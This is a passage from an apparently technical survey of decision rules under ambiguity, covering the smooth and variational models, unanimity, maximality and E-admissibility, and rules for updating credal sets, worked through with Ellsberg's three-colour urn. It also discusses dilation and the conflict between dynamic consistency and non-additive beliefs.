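The rules so far treat every distribution in the set alike, except for the extreme ones. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, instead let the agent assign a probability μ(p) to each distribution p. The value of an act is

V(f) = Σ μ(p) φ(E_p(f)),

where φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, the agent simply averages the distributions and maximises expected utility. If φ bends downwards, the agent dislikes acts whose expected value varies from one distribution to another.

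Suppose the agent gives probability 1/2 to b = 1/6 and 1/2 to b = 1/2. If φ is the square root, a bet on either colour is as good as a sure 0.311, so the agent takes a bet over a sure 0.3. If φ is the logarithm, a bet is only as good as a sure 0.289, the square root of 1/12, so the agent takes the sure 0.3. The agent's beliefs are the same in both cases, and only its attitude to ambiguity changes. Klibanoff and colleagues wanted this separation, which alpha-maxmin appears to offer but does not achieve. As φ bends more sharply, the value approaches the maxmin value, so they describe maxmin as a limiting case with infinite ambiguity aversion.

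The two models also differ for small stakes. A maxmin agent whose payoff does not yet depend on the urn buys a stake in blue only at a price below 1/6 per unit, and sells one only above 1/2. Between those prices it does not trade, however small the stake. An agent with the smooth preferences above buys a sufficiently small stake at any price below 1/3, because a smooth curve is almost straight over a short distance.

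The main weakness of the smooth model is that it needs μ. An agent that could not settle on a probability for blue must now settle on a probability for each possible probability of blue. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, give the model a foundation in preferences over ordinary acts, with particular attention to the case in which the agent believes that data could reveal the true distribution. That fits the urn, since someone could count the balls, but an agent whose world models are all wrong has no such true distribution to assign a probability to. Larry Epstein criticized the model in 2010 with Ellsberg-style thought experiments. *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, a reply, argues that the model handles these cases naturally and that they even show advantages over maxmin.

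Variational preferences, which Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini introduced in 2006, give distributions different standing without making them more or less probable. The value of an act is

V(f) = min [E_p(f) + c(p)], over all distributions p,

where the cost c(p) is at least 0 everywhere and exactly 0 for some distribution. A higher cost makes a distribution count for less, because it can determine an act's value only if the act does correspondingly badly under it. Maxmin is the special case in which the cost is 0 inside C and infinite outside. In another special case, the cost is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference distribution. The motive is to avoid a sharp line between distributions the agent takes fully seriously and those it ignores.

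Suppose the agent considers b = 1/3 the most plausible value and assigns the penalty k(b − 1/3)² to each other value between 1/6 and 1/2. For k of at least 3, each bet is worth 1/3 − 1/(4k). This value exceeds 0.3 when k is above 7.5, so an agent with k = 15 values a bet at about 0.317 and takes it.

The weakness of variational preferences is that the cost function is hard to justify, and its size relative to the payoffs affects choice. If the payoffs in the last example are ten times as large, the agent must choose between a bet that pays 10 on blue and a sure 3. The bet is now worth 10/6 + 15/36, or about 2.08, so the agent takes the sure payment. Because the payoffs have grown and the costs have not, the unfavourable distributions have more influence on the bet's value. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) note in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*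 that both maxmin and variational preferences rest on weakened forms of independence. Variational preferences allow this effect of scale because their axiom is weaker than maxmin's certainty independence, which rules it out.

### Rules that leave some options unranked

All of these rules force a ranking even where the evidence supports none. Truman Bewley's unanimity rule does not. An agent that follows it ranks f at least as high as g if and only if

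E_p(f) ≥ E_p(g) for every p in C.

In the urn problem, this rule leaves every pair of bets unranked, because b is below 0.3 under some distributions and above it under others, so either bet could be better. Unlike a maxmin agent, the agent satisfies full independence, but it cannot always compare two acts. The main weakness is that it may still have to choose between acts it cannot rank. Bewley proposed that it stay with the status quo unless an alternative is better under every distribution, which makes its choice depend on where it starts.

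*Objective and Subjective Rationality* combines the two approaches by giving the agent two rankings based on the same credal set, a unanimity ranking for what its evidence establishes and a maxmin ranking for choices it cannot avoid. *Recursive objective and subjective multiple priors* (Ceron and Vergopoulos, 2020) describes the key axiom, caution, which requires the agent to choose an unambiguous option over an ambiguous one unless its evidence supports the opposite ranking. Here, the evidence does not establish that either bet is better than 0.3, so the agent takes the 0.3. Frick and colleagues derive alpha-maxmin by replacing caution with a weaker condition, that the agent chooses f over g whenever f has both more security and more potential. Because the unanimity ranking reveals the credal set independently, the weight α is unique. This solves the identification problem for an agent that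 can report which comparisons it considers settled.

Other rules keep a set of acceptable options without ranking the options in it:

- *Maximality*, due to Peter Walley, keeps f unless some available g has E_p(g) > E_p(f) for every p in C.
- *E-admissibility*, which Isaac Levi championed, keeps f only if f has the highest expected value of all available options under at least one p in C.
- *Interval dominance* keeps f unless the lowest expected value of some g is above the highest expected value of f.

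The sure 0.3 is maximal, since neither bet beats it under every probability in the set. It is not E-admissible, because b and 2/3 − b sum to 2/3, so at least one of the bets is always worth 1/3 or more, which exceeds 0.3. Both bets are E-admissible, since blue is optimal when b is at least 1/3 and green is optimal when b is at most 1/3. Interval dominance excludes none of these options.

Each of the three rules gives a different result in a coin example from Troffaes. The agent has six options and knows that the probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.7.

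| Option | Heads | Tails | Range of expected value | Rules that keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | All three |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | All three |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | All three |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | None |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Maximality, interval dominance |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | Interval dominance |

Option 6 is worse than option 1 under every admissible distribution, by between 0.02 and 0.19. The main weakness of interval dominance is that it does not detect this, because it compares the highest expected value of one option with the lowest expected value of another, and these usually occur under different distributions. But it is faster than maximality. With n options, it requires only 2n lower and upper expectations, while maximality requires n² − n lower expectations of differences between options. Troffaes therefore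 suggests using interval dominance first to eliminate options. Every maximal option survives this step, and so does every E-admissible option, because all E-admissible options are maximal.

An agent using E-admissibility cannot choose by comparing options in pairs. The sure 0.3 is E-admissible against the bet on blue alone, and against the bet on green alone, but not when both bets are available. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) notes that the rule defines a set of choices directly, without a preference relation. A third option can thus affect which options survive, much as it can under minimax regret. The effect is easier to defend here, because for every possible value of b at least one of the two bets has a higher expected value than the sure 0.3.

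With all three rules, the agent never keeps more options after narrowing its credal set. A maxmin agent usually settles on a single option even when it knows nothing, so its choice doesn't show how much it knows. Keeping several options is useful when the agent may give an incomplete answer. *Skeptical binary inferences in multi-label problems with sets of probabilities* (2022) applies maximality and E-admissibility to classifiers, which can then return a partial prediction when the evidence does not settle every label. An agent that must act needs a further rule to choose between blue and green.

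### What randomising buys

Suppose the agent may also toss a fair coin and bet on blue if it lands heads and on green if it lands tails. The two bets hedge each other, so the toss has an expected value of 1/3 whatever b is. A maxmin agent therefore prefers it to the sure 0.3. No other mixture of the three options guarantees more, because at b = 1/3 both bets are worth 1/3. The toss also reduces the largest regret from 0.2 to 1/6.

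With the toss available, the sure 0.3 is no longer maximal. In Troffaes's example, choosing option 2 with probability 0.2 and option 3 with probability 0.8 has an expected payoff of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails, which beats the sure 2.35 of option 5. An E-admissible option can't be beaten this way, because it is best under some distribution and is therefore at least as good under that distribution as any average of the others.

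When the agent can randomise freely, maximality and E-admissibility coincide. Suppose f is not E-admissible, so it is not the best option under any distribution in a closed, convex set C. Then for each distribution in C, some other option beats f. By the minimax theorem, a single mixture of the options beats f under all of these distributions, so f is not maximal either. In the urn problem, the better of the two bets beats the sure 0.3 by at least 1/30 under every distribution, and the coin toss beats it by exactly this margin.

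Whether E-admissibility is right to exclude the sure 0.3 therefore depends on whether the agent can randomise. If it can, randomising between the two bets is better than taking the 0.3. If it cannot, E-admissibility requires it to give up a certain 0.3 for a bet that may be worth only 1/6, and it gains nothing from the other bet being worth 1/2 in that case.

Tossing a coin to choose between two bets on colours, each worth 1/6, helps a maxmin agent only if two conditions hold. First, the agent must value the toss colour by colour, as in Schmeidler's framework, where each state yields a lottery. If it instead treats the toss as an even chance of holding either bet, the toss is worth only 1/6. Second, the agent must commit itself to the result. Once the coin lands, the agent holds a bet on one colour, which it values at 1/6, and it would exchange this bet for the sure 0.3 it turned down.

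## Ways to update a capacity or a set

The rules so far evaluate acts before the agent has learned anything. Suppose someone now draws a ball from the three-colour urn and tells the agent that it is not green. An agent with a single distribution would apply Bayes' rule, but one with a capacity or a credal set must choose between several rules, all of which reduce to Bayes' rule when there is only one distribution. Caprio, Chen and colleagues (2025) state in *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* that no single operation deserves to be called "the" update of an imprecise model.

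### Why Bayes' rule splits

One way to define the conditional probability of an event A given E, where A is part of E, is as the payment m that makes the agent indifferent between two bets. The first bet pays 1 on A, 0 on the rest of E, and some amount x outside E. The second pays m throughout E and x outside it.

For an expected-utility agent, the bet is worth p(A) + x p(not-E) and the alternative is worth m p(E) + x p(not-E), so m = p(A)/p(E) for every x. For a CEU agent, the decision weights depend on how x ranks among the other payoffs, so different choices of x lead to different updating rules.

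- *Naive Bayes rule.* If x is 0, the worst payoff, the bet is worth v(A) and the alternative m v(E). Hence m = v(A)/v(E).
- *Dempster–Shafer rule.* If x is 1, the best payoff, the bet is worth v(A or not-E) and the alternative (1 − m) v(not-E) + m. Hence m = [v(A or not-E) − v(not-E)] / [1 − v(not-E)].
- *Prior-by-prior updating.* If x is m itself, the alternative pays m in every state, and the bet is worth (1 − m) v(A) + m v(A or not-E). Hence m = v(A) / [v(A) + 1 − v(A or not-E)].

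Asano and Kojima (2018), in *Consequentialism and Dynamic Consistency in Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, characterise the first two rules by comparisons of this kind. They also explain why the Dempster–Shafer rule is usually called pessimistic and the naive Bayes rule optimistic, labels that go back to axioms Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1993. An agent acts as if it would have received the best payoff had E not occurred under the Dempster–Shafer rule, and the worst payoff under the naive Bayes rule.

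Neither assumption has much to do with E. The choice x = m is less arbitrary, and Hill (2022), in *Updating confidence in beliefs*, gives a reason to prefer it. One of the two acts is constant only when x = m, and the value of a constant act does not depend on the agent's beliefs.

### The urn after "not green"

The difference also appears in the credal set, whose members assign different probabilities to "not green". This probability is 1/3 + b, so it ranges from 1/2 to 5/6. Learning "not green" is therefore evidence about which members to trust, and the agent must decide whether to use it that way.

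Prior-by-prior updating applies Bayes' rule separately to every distribution that gives E a positive probability, and keeps all the results. The probability of red becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + b), which runs from 2/3 at b = 1/6 down to 2/5 at b = 1/2. Since p(A | E) = p(A) / [p(A) + p(E without A)], it is lowest when p(A) is as small as possible and p(E without A) is as large as possible. With a convex capacity, one distribution in the core meets both conditions, so the capacity formula gives the lower end directly.

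Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the distributions that gave E the highest probability and applies Bayes' rule to those. In the urn, only the distribution with b = 1/2 remains.

| Rule | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Prior-by-prior | 2/5 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 3/5 |
| Dempster–Shafer | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| Maximum likelihood | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| Naive Bayes | 2/3 | 1/3 |

On the earlier reading of the urn's capacity, 30 undetermined balls may each be blue or green. The Dempster–Shafer rule counts all 30 as blue, along with the 15 known blue balls, which leaves 30 red balls and 45 blue ones. The naive Bayes rule discards the undetermined balls along with the green ones, which leaves 30 red and 15 blue. Prior-by-prior updating allows any number of the 30 to be blue. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) describes the general pattern for belief functions. The Dempster–Shafer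 rule keeps the mass of every event that overlaps E and moves it to the overlap, whereas the naive Bayes rule, which the paper calls the Geometric rule, keeps only the mass of events that lie wholly inside E.

The Dempster–Shafer rule and maximum likelihood agree here because the capacity is convex. For an event A inside E, the Dempster–Shafer upper probability of A given E is the highest p(A) divided by the highest p(E), and the two maxima may come from different distributions. Under maximum likelihood, it is the highest p(A)/p(E) among the distributions that maximise p(E). The results are the same if one distribution attains both maxima. Convexity guarantees this, because some distribution in the core of a convex capacity attains the bounds of every event in a nested chain. By the same argument, the naive Bayes rule amounts to keeping only the distributions that gave E the lowest probability.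 Beissner and Zierhut (2022), in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty*, study this minimum-likelihood rule for its technical properties and grant that it has little normative appeal.

If the capacity is not convex, maximum likelihood updating and the Dempster–Shafer rule can disagree. Take the earlier four-state example, whose credal set consists of (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2) and their mixtures. Suppose the agent learns that state 4 is not the true state. Only the first distribution gave this news probability 1, so maximum likelihood keeps only that distribution and gives state 3 probability 0. The second distribution gave state 3 its highest prior probability, 1/2, so the Dempster–Shafer formula gives state 3 an upper probability of (1/2)/1 = 1/2.

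### Bets that lose whatever happens

Selecting the members that predicted the news best looks like ordinary statistical good sense, but it can go badly wrong. Gong and Meng show this with an old puzzle about three prisoners, A, B and C. The authorities have picked one at random for parole and will execute the others. A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die. The guard must tell the truth, so the only unknown is the probability d that the guard names B when A is the lucky one. If the guard names B, A's chance of parole is

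(d/3) / (d/3 + 1/3) = d/(1 + d).

If d can be anywhere from 0 to 1, prior-by-prior updating gives A a range of chances from 0 to 1/2. Maximum likelihood and the Dempster–Shafer rule set d = 1 and give 1/2, while the naive Bayes rule sets d = 0 and gives 0. By symmetry, each rule gives the same answer if the guard names C.

An agent that uses maximum likelihood therefore knows in advance that A's chance will rise from 1/3 to 1/2 whatever the guard answers. It will sell a bet on A's parole for 0.40 today and buy it back for 0.45 tomorrow, for a certain loss of 0.05. The naive Bayes rule exposes the agent to the same loss in the opposite direction. Maximum likelihood goes wrong because an agent that hears "B" assumes the guard always names B when free to choose, while an agent that hears "C" assumes the guard always names C. Either assumption could be true, but not both.

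Prior-by-prior updating never causes a sure loss of this kind. Each member's original probability for an event is an average of its conditional probabilities, so the new intervals cannot all lie above the old one, or all below it. Gong and Meng note that this is why authors such as Walley regard prior-by-prior updating as the only coherent rule. However, its intervals can be wide. Gong and Meng prove that, for a convex capacity, they always contain the intervals given by the other two rules. In the prisoners' case, an exact chance of 1/3 widens to an interval from 0 to 1/2, whichever name the guard gives.

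### Dilation

Dilation occurs when an event's probability interval widens whatever the outcome of an observation. The urn is not an example, because the probability of red widens from exactly 1/3 to an interval if we learn "not green" but becomes exactly 0 if we learn "green".

The simplest case uses two coins, a fair one and one that lands heads with an unknown probability q, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The agent is sure that the tosses are independent. Someone tosses both coins out of sight and reports only whether they match. The probability of a match is q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2, whatever q is. If the coins match, the fair coin shows heads only if both do, so the probability that it shows heads is (q/2)/(1/2) = q. If they do not match, it is 1 − q. Under prior-by-prior updating, the probability that the fair coin shows heads therefore goes from exactly 1/2 to the whole interval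 from 0 to 1, whichever report the agent hears. A maxmin agent that would have paid almost 1/2 for a bet on heads would now pay nothing.

Each distribution in the set updates in the ordinary way. If q is 0.9, a match is good evidence for heads and a mismatch for tails. An agent that doesn't know q knows that the report is evidence, but not whether it favours heads or tails. Dilation occurs only if the set contains a distribution under which the event and the report are independent, according to a theorem of Seidenfeld and Wasserman that Gong and Meng cite. Here that distribution has q = 1/2, and a match favours heads when q is above 1/2 and tails when q is below it.

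An agent that keeps only the two intervals also loses the link between them. The lowest probability of heads after a match occurs at q = 0, and the lowest after a mismatch at q = 1, so no member of the set gives heads probability 0 in both cases. For every member, the probability of heads averaged over the two reports is still 1/2.

Maximum-likelihood updating leaves the interval for these coins just as wide, because every value of q gave a match the same probability and the rule therefore discards none of them. Beissner and Zierhut prove that only maximum-likelihood updating guarantees what they call ambiguity containment, a condition meant to stop new information from creating new uncertainty. The condition cannot exclude every case of dilation, since dilation still occurs with the two coins under this rule.

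The result changes if the agent does not assume independence. Gong and Meng discuss an example of Andrew Gelman's in which a fair coin replaces the first coin and a fight between a boxer and a wrestler replaces the second. The agent knows nothing about the fighters' chances or how the fight might depend on the coin. A witness reports that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. After prior-by-prior updating, the probability of heads and the probability that the boxer won can again each be anywhere between 0 and 1. The Dempster–Shafer rule keeps the probability of heads at 1/2 and moves the boxer's chance from complete ignorance to exactly 1/2. It would have done the same if the witness had reported the opposite.

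Gong and Meng trace the disagreement to what the witness's report means. If the witness saw both events and noticed that they agreed, the relation between them is still unknown, and the wide interval is reasonable. If the witness knows that the coin somehow decides the fight, the boxer's chance is 1/2. This distinction seems the most useful way to choose between the two rules. The Dempster–Shafer rule suits information about how the world works, and prior-by-prior updating suits information about what happened on one occasion. An agent that learns from a stream of observations mostly receives the second kind.

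### Rules between the extremes

Prior-by-prior updating keeps every distribution that gave the observed event positive probability, while maximum likelihood updating keeps only those that gave it the highest probability. Kovach (2015), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, gives an example in which three experts forecast the economy. The first gave the event that then occurred a probability of 5/12, the second 10/12 and the third 11/12. Maximum likelihood updating keeps only the third expert's forecast, though the second did nearly as well. Prior-by-prior updating keeps all three and treats the first the same as the others.

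Kovach's partial Bayesian updating keeps the distributions that pass a likelihood test and applies Bayes' rule to them:

One way to update a set C of probabilities on an event E is to keep only the members that give E a high enough probability, relative to the maximum over C, and condition each of them on E. For a threshold ρ, the updated set is C_E = { p(· | E) : p in C and p(E) ≥ ρ × max q(E) }, where the maximum is over all q in C.

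The threshold ρ lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on the event. At 0 the rule is prior-by-prior updating, and at 1 it is maximum likelihood. In the urn, a threshold of 0.6 or less keeps the whole set, because the lowest value, b = 1/6, gives "not green" a probability of 1/2, which is 0.6 times the maximum of 5/6. A threshold of 0.8 keeps b from 1/3 to 1/2, so the updated probability of red lies between 2/5 and 1/2 and that of blue between 1/2 and 3/5.

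Kovach shows that any threshold above 0 can make early evidence count for too much. Suppose an agent considers every probability of heads from 0.2 to 0.8 and updates by maximum likelihood. If the first toss lands heads, it keeps only 0.8, and tails on the next toss cannot bring the other values back. If the results come in the opposite order, it ends with 0.2. If it learns both at once, it keeps only 1/2. The agent can avoid this by storing the original set and applying the test to the whole record each time, but it must then remember distributions it has stopped using.

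In Hill's rule, the agent has a nested family of credal sets, with larger sets representing beliefs it holds with more confidence. When it learns E, it removes from each set the distributions that gave E a probability below a threshold, which is lower for larger sets, and applies Bayes' rule to the rest. If no distributions remain in a set, the agent discards it and uses the next larger one. The agent uses larger sets for decisions with higher stakes.

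For example, an investor may have one exact model of the market at low confidence, several models with the same parameter values at medium confidence, and further models with other parameter values at high confidence. If prices then move in a way that was almost impossible under the exact model, that model fails its test, and the investor is left with the wider set of alternatives even for small decisions. None of the rules described so far can widen the set in this way, because they all reduce to Bayes' rule when the set has one member. An agent that starts with one wrong model therefore keeps it. The weak point of Hill's rule is how to set the thresholds. Any long record of data has a tiny probability under every model, so the thresholds must vary with the event. Hill infers them from the agent's preferences, which doesn't help someone who has to design the agent.

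Suleymanov (2025), in *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating*, describes an agent that acts on a single distribution but does not fully trust it. The agent has a benchmark prior, its best guess, within a set of plausible priors. After learning that event E occurred, it finds the plausible priors that gave E the highest probability. If there are several, it picks the one whose posterior is closest to the benchmark's posterior in Kullback–Leibler divergence. It then applies Bayes' rule to that prior.

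In Suleymanov's version of the urn, the agent knows that there are at least 20 blue and 10 green balls, and its benchmark is 30 red, 40 blue and 20 green. On learning "not green", it adopts the composition that makes this event most likely, which has 50 blue balls, and gives red 3/8 and blue 5/8. Updating the benchmark by Bayes' rule would give 3/7 and 4/7. On learning "not red", it keeps the benchmark, because all plausible priors give that event the same probability. The model is meant for people who show no aversion to ambiguity but still do not follow Bayes' rule, and experiments find a fair number of them. But the prisoners' objection applies to the model because it selects priors by maximum likelihood.

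Experiments offer some support for rules between prior-by-prior and maximum likelihood updating. According to Hill, Cohen and colleagues found in 2000 more evidence for prior-by-prior updating than for maximum likelihood. Later, Baillon and colleagues found that people's sets of probabilities shrink as they learn, but not to a single distribution. In 2019, Bland and Rosokha found that a likelihood threshold fitted non-Bayesian subjects better than either extreme.

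### Starting from complete ignorance

Suppose that a new drug cures 75 of the first 100 patients, and that the agent began with no information about it. The most literal way to represent this ignorance is a credal set that contains every distribution over sequences of patient outcomes. With this set, the agent learns nothing about the next patient under prior-by-prior updating or any of the rules that select by likelihood. Some distributions in the set assigned probability 1 to exactly the 100 results that occurred, so all of these rules keep them. Some of these distributions assign probability 1 to the next patient's recovery, and others assign it probability 0.

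The first restriction is therefore that each member of the set must connect the next patient to the earlier ones. The usual assumption is that patients respond independently, each with the same unknown probability θ of a cure. Hill makes this assumption and lets the set contain every prior over θ. Maximum likelihood now gives the next patient a probability of cure of exactly 0.75, and after a single cure it would have given a probability of 1. Under prior-by-prior updating, the data still have no effect. One prior in the set puts all its weight on θ = 0.1, and 75 cures do not change that. The same holds for every other value strictly between 0 and 1, so the probability of a cure still ranges over the whole interval, and would even after a million patients.

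Gong and Meng prove a general version. If an event A has lower probability 0 and upper probability 1, and every member of the set gives E at least some fixed positive probability, then A still has bounds 0 and 1 after the agent learns E. The lower probability stays at 0 because a member that gives A probability 0 also gives "A and E" probability 0, so it still gives A probability 0 after Bayes' rule. The same argument applied to "not A" shows that the upper probability stays at 1. The naive Bayes rule has the same defect.

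One remedy is a likelihood test. If the agent keeps only the values of θ whose likelihood is at least a tenth of the highest, the probability of a cure lies between about 0.65 and 0.83. In Hill's theory, the range of probabilities the agent uses depends on the stakes of the decision, so the agent may use only values close to 0.75 when the stakes are low and nearly the whole interval when they are high.

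Another remedy is to restrict the set and keep prior-by-prior updating. Removing the priors that put all their probability on one value of θ is not enough, because others are nearly as concentrated and respond almost as slowly to data. The restriction must also limit how concentrated the remaining priors are. The beta distributions are a standard family of priors for θ, and each acts like a record of s earlier patients, a share t of whom recovered. After the trial, such a prior gives the next patient a recovery probability of (st + 75)/(s + 100). If s has no upper limit, this can take any value between 0 and 1. If s is at most 2, it lies between 75/102 and 77/102, or about 0.735 and 0.755, although t may still be anything between 0 and 1. The agent thus starts with no opinion about the first patient and learns quickly. The theorem does not apply, because priors with t near 0 give the observed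 record a probability close to 0, and no positive lower bound holds for the whole set.

Data narrow only the beliefs they bear on. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) separates a prior into a part about the distribution of the data and a part about what that distribution leaves open, and shows that prior-by-prior updating revises only the first. Suppose that 80 per cent of patients report back and 75 per cent of those say they recovered. Then between 60 and 80 per cent of all patients recovered, depending on what happened to the patients who did not report. A larger trial will estimate the two reported figures more precisely, but an agent with no opinion about the missing patients will keep the 20-point gap until someone finds out what happened to them.

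## Why updating can overturn a plan

The three-colour urn is enough to show how a maxmin agent that updates prior by prior comes to abandon its plan.

### The reversal in the urn

Someone has drawn a ball and will tell the agent only whether it is green. The agent wins 1 if the ball is green. If it is not, the agent must bet on red or blue. Before being told, the agent can compare two plans: betting on blue after "not green", which is equivalent to the act blue-or-green, and betting on red, which is equivalent to red-or-green.

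| Time of evaluation | Blue-or-green | Red-or-green |
|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| After "not green" | 1/3 | 2/5 |
| After "green" | 1 | 1 |

Before hearing anything, the agent values the blue plan above the red plan by 1/6. After hearing "not green", it values each plan at the lower end of the posterior interval for that plan's color, so it bets on red. After hearing "green", it values the two plans equally. In both cases, the agent now rates the plan it first judged worse at least as highly as the other.

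The blue plan loses its advantage because the report rules out green, which had compensated for a shortage of blue balls. The agent then evaluates the bet on blue as if the urn held 15 blue balls, and the bet on red as if it held 45.

An agent that foresees this expects to end up with red-or-green, worth 1/2. It would therefore pay up to 1/6 beforehand to commit to the blue plan. It would pay just as much to avoid hearing the report, because without it the agent would choose blue-or-green.

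Other updating rules can also overturn plans, some of them in different cases. Under maximum likelihood and the Dempster–Shafer rule, the agent prefers blue after learning "not green", so it keeps to the blue plan. If green pays 0 instead of 1, however, the agent prefers red beforehand and switches to blue after "not green" under these two rules, while under prior-by-prior updating it keeps to the red plan. Under the naive Bayes rule, the agent also prefers red after "not green", so it keeps and overturns the same plans as under prior-by-prior updating.

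After learning "not green", the agent faces the same bets in both problems, whatever green would have paid. If it ignores that payoff, it must prefer the same colour in both, but its initial preferences favour blue in one and red in the other.

### The impossibility theorem

The conflict doesn't depend on the numbers in the urn. If an agent is dynamically consistent and consequentialist for every event it considers possible, its initial preferences satisfy the sure-thing principle. If it also follows Choquet expected utility, its capacity must be additive, which makes it an expected-utility agent.

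*Consistent Dynamic Choice and Non-Expected Utility Preferences* (Lapied and Toquebeuf, 2007) gives a short proof of the first claim. The proof starts with two acts, f and g, that have the same payoff outside an event E. Replacing that payoff with any other common payoff gives two new acts, f′ and g′.

1. By dynamic consistency, the agent prefers f to g beforehand exactly when it prefers f to g after learning E.
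2. By consequentialism, an agent that has learned E is indifferent between f and f′, and between g and g′. It therefore prefers f to g exactly when it prefers f′ to g′.
3. By dynamic consistency again, it prefers f′ to g′ after learning E exactly when it prefers f′ to g′ beforehand.

The common payoff outside E therefore does not affect the initial ranking, as the sure-thing principle requires. In the urn example, E is "not green", and the common payoff is the payoff on green.

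For a CEU agent, additive beliefs follow from this. Bayes' rule split into three for capacities because the conditional probability of A given E depended on the common payoff outside E. Under the sure-thing principle it cannot, so the three formulas must agree:

v(A) / v(E) = [v(A or not-E) − v(not-E)] / [1 − v(not-E)] = v(A) / [v(A) + 1 − v(A or not-E)].

Suppose that v(A) lies strictly between 0 and v(E). Equating the first and last expressions gives v(A or not-E) = v(A) + 1 − v(E). Substituting this into the middle expression and setting the result equal to the first gives v(E) + v(not-E) = 1, and so v(A or not-E) = v(A) + v(not-E). Since E can be any event, the capacity is additive, apart from degenerate cases that need separate treatment. The urn's capacity is not additive, because the three rules do not all agree on blue after "not green".

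Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton published a version of the result in 1993 in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs Must Be Bayesian*. In *Neo-additive capacities and updating*, Eichberger, Grant and Lefort (2009) credit them and Eichberger and Kelsey (1996) with showing that dynamically consistent, consequentialist updating of Choquet expected utility preferences makes beliefs additive. Paolo Ghirardato proved in 2002 that dynamic consistency and consequentialism, together with Savage's postulates other than the sure-thing principle, yield expected utility and Bayes' rule. He regarded the step from those two principles to the sure-thing principle as folk wisdom in decision theory.

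These theorems apply the principles to every event, but an agent usually faces one information structure and may care about consistency only there. Rakesh Sarin and Peter Wakker showed in 1998 that if a CEU agent works backwards through a fixed tree, its beliefs can be non-additive only at the last stage. If the agent first learns whether the ball is green, its capacity must be additive across that split. The urn's capacity is not, since v(RB) + v(G) is 2/3 rather than 1, and v(B) + v(G) is 1/3 while v(BG) is 2/3.

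An agent that meets this condition can still have non-additive beliefs about whether a ball that is not green is red or blue. It might give green a probability of exactly 1/3 and value a bet on red and a bet on blue at less than 1/3 each. But if it prefers a bet on red to a bet on blue, it must also prefer a bet on red or green to a bet on blue or green, so it cannot make Ellsberg's choices.

Epstein and Schneider show that, for a maxmin agent, ambiguity can remain at every stage of a tree if the credal set has a suitable shape, though on this tree that shape also rules out the urn preferences. With several agents, even a restriction to the relevant trees may not preserve ambiguity. *On dynamic consistency in ambiguous games* (Ellis 2018) considers players who each know only their own type and who initially differ only in their tastes. If each player satisfies both principles on her own information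 structure, they all act as expected-utility maximisers about types. Because the players share their initial beliefs, those beliefs must suit everyone's information at once.

### Choosing in stages and choosing once

The theorems of Ghirardato and of Sarin and Wakker seem to disagree about how much ambiguity can remain. Lapied and Toquebeuf attribute the difference to the easily overlooked premise that a choice made in stages is equivalent to the one-shot choice it reduces to. Under this premise, two acts with the same payoff in every state are equally good, whatever the agent learns along the way and in whatever order.

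Under this premise, redrawing the tree doesn't change the value of any act. Suppose there are four states, and the agent first learns whether the true state is among 1 and 2 or among 3 and 4. Its capacity must be additive across that split. The same acts have the same value on a tree that first separates 1 and 3 from 2 and 4, so the capacity must also be additive across this second split. Together, the two conditions make the capacity additive everywhere.

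The urn argument also depends on the premise. The agent ranked blue-or-green above red-or-green as bets settled at once, and the argument works only if the agent ranks the two plans it would carry out after a report the same way. An agent that rejects the premise could rank the bets one way when no report is coming and the other way when one is. It would then have no initial preference for the blue plan that the report could overturn. Such an agent cares about when it learns things, even when the payoffs are fixed and it has nothing left to decide.

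The same three assumptions constrain choice when the probabilities are known. Karni and Schmeidler showed in 1991 that, given consequentialism and the reduction of staged lotteries to single ones, dynamic consistency is equivalent to the independence axiom. In a 2009 paper, Lapied and Toquebeuf study how to keep ambiguity by either letting the reduction hold for only some events or relaxing consequentialism. A third way is to give up dynamic consistency, as an agent does when it updates prior by prior and follows its current preferences.

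### The charge of irrationality

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, draw the opposite conclusion from the conflict. They argue that the problem is the urn preferences themselves, which look reasonable only until someone asks what they imply over time. Their 2008 draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, borrows a test from Gilboa and Schmeidler under which a choice is rational if the agent does not regret it after someone explains the decision without adding information. The draft then goes through the ways an agent might cope with the reversal and finds something embarrassing in each.

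A naive agent doesn't foresee that it will change its mind. Suppose it holds a bet on red-or-green and can pay 0.1 for the right to choose between red and blue after the report, still winning if the ball is green. It expects to choose blue, so it values the offer at 2/3 − 0.1, or about 0.57, compared with 0.5 for its current bet. It pays, hears "not green" and bets on red. Its payoff in every state is now 0.1 less than its original bet would have given.

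A sophisticated agent foresees the change of mind, so it declines the offer and avoids the sure loss. But it would also pay to avoid hearing a free report. Wakker argued in 1988 that this aversion to information is typical of theories that depart from expected utility. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare the agent to a statistician who prefers not to look at all the available data. They find this preference especially odd here, because the usual reason for introducing ambiguity is that the agent lacks reliable information.

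An agent might instead simply resolve to carry out its original plan. Suppose it can pay 0.3 beforehand to raise the payoff on green from 0 to 1, and will bet on red or blue if the ball is not green. If it pays, its best plan is to bet on blue, which is worth 2/3 − 0.3, or about 0.37. If it does not pay, its best plan is to bet on red, which is worth 1/3. After learning that the ball is not green, it therefore bets on blue if it has paid and on red if it has not, although the payoffs of the remaining bets differ between the two cases only by the 0.3 already spent. Al-Najjar and Weinstein call this sensitivity to sunk cost, an error that economics teachers try to train their students to avoid.

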